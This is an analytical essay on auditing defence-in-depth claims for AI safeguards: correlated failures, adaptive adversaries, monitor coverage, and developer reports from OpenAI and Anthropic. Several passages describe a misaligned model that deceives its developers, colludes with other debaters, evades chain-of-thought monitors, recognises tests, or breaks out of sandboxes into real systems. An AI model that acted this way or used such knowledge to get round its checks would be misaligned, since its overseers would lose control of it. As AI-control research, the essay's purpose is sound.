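These numbers come from a simulation that He and Yu wrote, which used no real models. He and Yu chose the probability that a reviewer would err on corrupted evidence, and the "different models" were only labels. The simulation therefore can't show that real models from different developers would fail together. He and Yu have prepared 120 tasks to test this with real models but leave the runs to later work. In one task, a monitoring service wrongly reports that nobody is using a database, while two other sources show the active connections.

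He and Yu also propose counting the smallest number of faults that could reach enough reviewers to get an action approved, which requires no probabilities. If an action needs three votes out of five and three reviewers rely on one data feed, the count is one. Adding reviewers without requiring more votes can never raise it. They stress that the count isn't a probability of safety and covers only the faults on the assessor's list. The reviewers with separate evidence but the same model have a count of two under majority voting, because the list leaves out faults in the model itself.

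Testing real layers with a deliberate fault can supply part of the missing common-cause estimate. Suppose testers feed one corrupted log to three layers, and all three fail together on 74% of dangerous actions. If the log is corrupted in one case in 1,000, this fault alone causes joint failure in 0.074% of cases. The test measures only the 74%, so the corruption rate has to come from another source, such as maintenance records.

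### An adversary who makes weaknesses coincide

The objection that an intelligent adversary can make unrelated failures happen together also applies to lists of shared conditions. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), a blog post in favour of layering, concedes that a powerful misaligned AI might break every safeguard at once, which would make the correlation between failures 1.

Shared causes are a serious problem for Dung and Mai's table, which lists deception and collusion in separate columns. Debate and representation engineering look complementary there partly because deception threatens only representation engineering and collusion threatens only debate. But a capable AI that wanted to escape control might both deceive its developers and collude with the other debater.

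The adversary still needs a weakness in every layer, so an assessor can estimate this risk separately. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the model is hostile and able to plan around its safeguards. If it is, each of three layers independently has a 50% chance of containing a weakness that the model can find and use. The model then defeats all three with probability 12.5%, which adds 0.25 percentage points to the risk of joint failure. That is more than twice the 0.11% from the beta-factor example, and an assessor who listed only accidental causes would have missed it.

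The blog post replies that the AI doesn't know exactly which defences are in place. This secrecy could help a lot. If it cut the model's chance of beating each layer from 50% to 20%, the added risk would fall from 0.25% to 0.016%. A model might still learn about its safeguards from published research or by testing them, though each test would give the layers a chance to catch it. Secrecy can also fail for every layer at once, for example if the model finds a document that describes them all. A 10% chance of that would raise the added risk from 0.016% to about 0.04%.

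## Checking a published reliability figure

As an illustration, suppose a developer says that any dangerous action by its AI agent must get past three layers. A set of fixed rules misses 2% of dangerous actions, and two language-model judges miss 5% and 10%. The developer multiplies these rates and claims that only 0.01% of dangerous actions, or one in 10,000, will get through. An outsider may have only a few paragraphs to judge this claim by, so it helps to know what to ask and which way a poor answer would bias the figure.

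| Question | A good answer | With a bad answer, the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure? | names the harm and the unit, and explains how late alerts and referrals count | too low if late alerts count as catches, too high if trivial slips count as failures |
| Which cases skip a layer? | lists every route to the model, including internal tests, with its share of cases | too low |
| Do the rates come from the same cases? | every layer judged every case, or each judged what earlier layers let through | too low or too high |
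| Did anyone measure joint failure? | gives the number of joint misses, the number of cases and an interval | usually too low |
| What doubt do the layers share? | names facts that could worsen several layers, with a probability for each | too low |
| Did the attacker adapt? | testers attacked the whole stack, and the developer reports their best method | too low for anyone who can choose the case |
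| Do the rates hold for the current model? | the developer retested every layer after the last change | too low or too high |

### Putting the questions to a developer

A monitor's alert should count as a catch only if the response comes before the harm is done. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, it expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A response on this schedule could interrupt a long attack, but an agent can delete a database in seconds.

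The same monitoring system has two stages. Classifiers read the model's internal activations and pass what they flag to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the investigators see only what the classifiers pass on, a dangerous action gets through when either stage misses it. If the two judges in the developer's claim worked this way and failed independently, the pair would miss 14.5% of dangerous actions instead of 0.5%, and the whole stack would let through 0.29%, 29 times the published figure.

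Layers also protect only the cases that reach them. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said that, based on retrospective testing, it believed its production safeguards at the time would have prevented this. If so, the model was running without at least some of those safeguards, and the failure rates of the missing ones were irrelevant. In the illustrative claim, if 1% of dangerous actions happen in a test environment with both judges switched off, the joint failure rate rises from 0.01% to about 1%.

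OpenAI has since answered the question of coverage fairly well. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring requirement applies to all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then extended it to all tool use by Sol's successor, Astra. The requirement therefore leaves out weaker models and work without tools. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers, which gives a developer a reason to exempt some traffic, so an auditor should ask what has been exempted.

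Whether a product estimate holds depends partly on which cases the developer used to measure each rate. If the developer tested the first judge only on actions that had got past the rules, and the second only on actions that had got past both the rules and the first judge, the product is exact for that mix of cases, even if the layers aren't independent, and the 0.01% would stand. But if each rate came from a separate collection of cases, the product could be too high or too low. Testing a judge on the red team's hardest cases will overstate its failure rate, and testing it on a familiar public benchmark will probably understate it.

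The best evidence about joint failure is a count of how often the safeguards failed together. OpenAI came close to this with a small joint test. It took a small set of internal deployments in which a model had pursued misaligned actions and replayed them with new safeguards switched on. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity.

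The result doesn't give a general failure rate, though, because OpenAI selected cases where something had already gone wrong. Suppose an old monitor and a new one each miss 10% of dangerous actions, independently. The new one will catch 90% of the actions that the old one missed, although it is no better overall. Someone who rates an action's severity after learning that the safeguards missed it may also be too lenient, so the developer should finalize the ratings before the replay.

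A good account of uncertainty that affects several safeguards at once includes what the tests couldn't settle. OpenAI cautions in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. It asks readers to consider that result alongside its findings on evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognise a test). If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, both its training and a monitor of its reasoning may look better than they are.

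Developers often test against both old and new attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes testing Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds and against new automated attacks. An auditor should assess the two sets of results separately. A low failure rate on old jailbreaks shows that the repairs worked, while new attacks are a better guide to what a determined user could do. If one of 1,000 old jailbreaks succeeds and 20 of 100 new ones do, the pooled failure rate is 1.9%, although the rates are 0.1% for old jailbreaks and 20% for new ones. The auditor should also ask whether the attackers faced the model alone or the whole stack, and how many attempts they had.

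A new model can strengthen some layers and weaken others. OpenAI found Astra better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. But Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that some monitors read. It can also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

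Suppose an older model attempts a dangerous action in 2% of the situations that could prompt one, and a monitor independently misses 10% of those attempts. A dangerous action then gets through in 0.2% of the situations. A new model attempts one in only 1% of them, but the monitor misses 20% of its attempts, so the rate is still 0.2%. An auditor who multiplied the new model's 1% by the monitor's old 10% miss rate would get 0.1%, half the true rate.

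Weaker monitoring can also make a model look better behaved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol. If the flags came from a monitor that misses more of Astra's misbehaviour than Sol's, the true improvement is smaller. The developer could check this by having people review a random sample of the tasks the monitor didn't flag.

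### Correcting the 0.01%

Suppose the audit of the illustrative claim finds that all three layers check every dangerous action, that any one of them can block it, and that the developer tested the current versions. But the developer tested each layer separately and never measured how often they fail together.

The auditor first adjusts for the two judges failing together. In Yang's test, pairs of language-model judges had 1.22 to 1.44 multiplication-equivalent layers (the number of independent layers that would fail together equally often) when referrals counted as misses. The auditor uses 1.3. The geometric mean of the judges' 5% and 10% miss rates is 7.07%, and raising it to the power 1.3 gives a joint miss rate of 3.2%, compared with 0.5% under independence. Multiplying by the rules' 2% miss rate gives 0.064%, about six times the published figure. Yang's full range would give 0.044% to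 0.079%, but Yang tested other judges with different failure rates, so the true value could lie outside those bounds.

The auditor also thinks there is a 2% chance that the tests missed a whole class of dangerous actions. If they did, attackers will find that class and use nothing else, and the stack will fail half the time. The expected joint failure rate is then

0.98 × 0.064% + 0.02 × 50% = 1.06%,

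or about 1.1%. This is more than a hundred times the developer's figure, and the missed class accounts for 94% of it. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change | Expected joint failure |
|---|---|
| no change | 1.06% |
| the judges fail independently | 1.01% |
| the judges overlap completely | 1.10% |
| the rules miss 1% instead of 2% | 1.03% |
| the chance of a missed class is 1% | 0.56% |
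| the chance of a missed class is 5% | 2.6% |
| the stack fails on a tenth of the missed class instead of half | 0.26% |
| the missed class would be only a tenth of dangerous actions | 0.16% |

Making the judges independent would lower the expected rate by about 0.05 percentage points, while halving the chance of a missed class would lower it by 0.5. So the developer would do better to look for untested kinds of action than to buy a judge from another company. The last row applies if most dangerous actions are accidents. The expected rate is then about a sixth as high, because an agent that goes wrong by accident won't seek out the missed class the way an attacker would.

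The calculation still assumes that the rules fail independently of the judges. Joint failure on the tested kinds of action is 2% multiplied by the share of the rules' misses that both judges also miss. If that share were 25% instead of 3.2%, joint failure on those actions would be 0.5%, and the overall expected rate would be 1.5%. Measuring the share takes little work, because the judges only need to review the test actions that the rules missed.

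The developer may fairly object that the auditor made up the 2% chance of a missed class. The auditor can answer by calculating how small that chance would have to be for the claim to hold. Even if the stack never failed on the tested kinds of action, the published 0.01% would require a chance below 1 in 5,000. If the developer needed only 0.1%, the chance would have to be below about 1 in 1,400, given the 0.064% from the judges. That much confidence about attacks nobody has tried seems hard to justify.

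Some evidence could still lower the estimate. Suppose the developer hires a red team that hasn't seen the original tests and would have a 70% chance of finding a missed class if one existed. If the team finds nothing, the chance of a missed class falls from 2% to about 0.6%, and the expected joint failure rate falls to 0.37%. The 70% figure is itself a judgement, but the team's record of finding planted weaknesses would give some basis for it.

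As in the slang example, the auditor should report the two possible rates, 0.064% and 50%, along with the 1.1% average.

### What developers and official reports claim

Real developers are often more cautious in their documents than the one in the example. In its overview of Astra, OpenAI doesn't multiply failure rates or claim that failures are independent. It mostly compares Astra with Sol, and describes alignment as the main safeguard against misaligned behaviour and monitoring as an additional layer. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting the decline in monitorability, even though the decline weakens its case for the launch.

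OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes defence in depth with four layers. During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxing (running the model in an isolated environment) and monitoring. Alignment and system-level controls matter more as the model gains wider access. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether the protections together are enough for the model's capabilities and access.

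This judgement covers the whole stack, as it should, but an outsider can't check it without knowing what would count as insufficient. One way to tell whether such a review affects decisions is to see whether it ever stops a release. OpenAI says it has held back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. That is evidence that models don't always pass, though it doesn't give a failure rate for those that do.

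In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. A developer that recognizes this difficulty has good reason not to publish a figure like 0.01%.

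According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but only for reinforcement learning, not deployment. Some of them could make the layers less dependent on one another. For example, OpenAI recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. If graders saw it, training might teach the model to hide bad intentions instead of dropping them, and the monitor that reads its reasoning would fail just when the training had failed.

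OpenAI also recommends attacking every service that a model could access during training, such as an internet cache. Several sandboxes might use the same cache, so a flaw in it could defeat all of them. Neither recommendation requires estimating a probability, and an auditor can ask whether a developer has followed them.

Anthropic rates risk in words and by comparison with other models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the company had assessed a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, as posing very low alignment risk, and reports no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi quotes the resulting rating as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". Anthropic also concluded that catastrophic risks from deploying Claude Opus 4.8 "remain low given our current mitigations".

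Describing the risk in words is defensible when nobody has a good estimate of joint failure, and it avoids the false precision of multiplying failure rates. But a verbal rating is harder to check. One reader might take "very low" to mean 1% and another 0.001%, and only the first figure could still be right if there were a 2% chance that the tests missed something important. A rating made by comparison also repeats any mistake in the earlier assessment. If Anthropic overlooked a weakness in Fable 5 that Opus 5 shares, both ratings are too favourable, and their agreement isn't independent evidence.

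Anthropic also chose safeguards for Claude Sonnet 5 by comparing it with other models. It found Sonnet 5 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, so it applied safeguards similar to those for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which are more capable than Sonnet 5. This is cautious about how much harm a failure could do, but it doesn't establish how often the safeguards fail, because a filter may miss more of a weaker model's answers than a stronger one's.

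The international reports also argue for layering in general terms. Bengio and colleagues write in their 2026 report that because individual safeguards have limits, defence in depth "may be needed" to prevent certain harmful outcomes. They warn policymakers that evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses is limited, and that developers vary widely in how much they disclose. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, the report illustrates layering with a Swiss cheese diagram, which doesn't provide a failure rate an auditor could use.

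The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring "strengthens overall protection". That holds only if the extra layers catch cases that the others miss, so a developer who cites the update still has to show how much protection its own extra layers add.

### Tests in which models reached outside systems

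After the Hugging Face breach in 2026, Anthropic reported signs that some of its models had also broken into real systems during tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. When similar protections fail at two developers, an auditor should ask whether the developers shared a testing partner or a configuration.

At OpenAI, containment clearly failed, and monitoring was less complete than it is now. OpenAI says the incident showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident and early evidence of Astra's cyber capabilities as the two reasons for the company's urgent work on monitoring, alignment and containment.

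OpenAI repaired its own research systems. Help Net Security reports that the company strengthened the isolation of untrusted code, tightened network restrictions, reduced standing privileges and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. These repairs suggest weaknesses in OpenAI's own set-up, but they don't rule out a contribution from an outside partner.

These repairs and Anthropic's disclosure don't establish whether the incidents at the two companies had a common cause. An auditor would need to know who built each test environment, who set its network permissions, and whether both environments relied on the same software or supplier. If one partner configured both, a single mistake could have exposed both companies, and perhaps the partner's other clients too. If each company configured its own, the resemblance might come from a common practice. The Free Press Journal notes that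 models can plan and carry out attacks, particularly when safeguards are lowered. Developers have an obvious reason to lower safeguards when measuring what a model can do.

That practice can be a common cause of failure within a single developer's stack, whatever the answer about partners. Suppose one test run in 1,000 starts with a configuration error that disables all three layers of the illustrative stack, and that dangerous actions are spread evenly over the runs. Every dangerous action in the faulty runs gets through, so about 0.11% get through overall, eleven times the published 0.01%. Improving the layers would hardly lower this rate. In terms of the beta factor, the error is a shared cause, and testing each layer separately would not reveal it.

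OpenAI now believes that developers should train frontier models with no live internet access. It describes sandboxes that restrict the model's privileges, virtual machines that isolate its work from the underlying computer, and network perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out. This testing addresses the questions about adaptive attackers and newer models well, because the attackers improve along with the models being contained. The three barriers might still share a weakness, so an auditor should ask whether any one account, configuration file or software update could open all of them.
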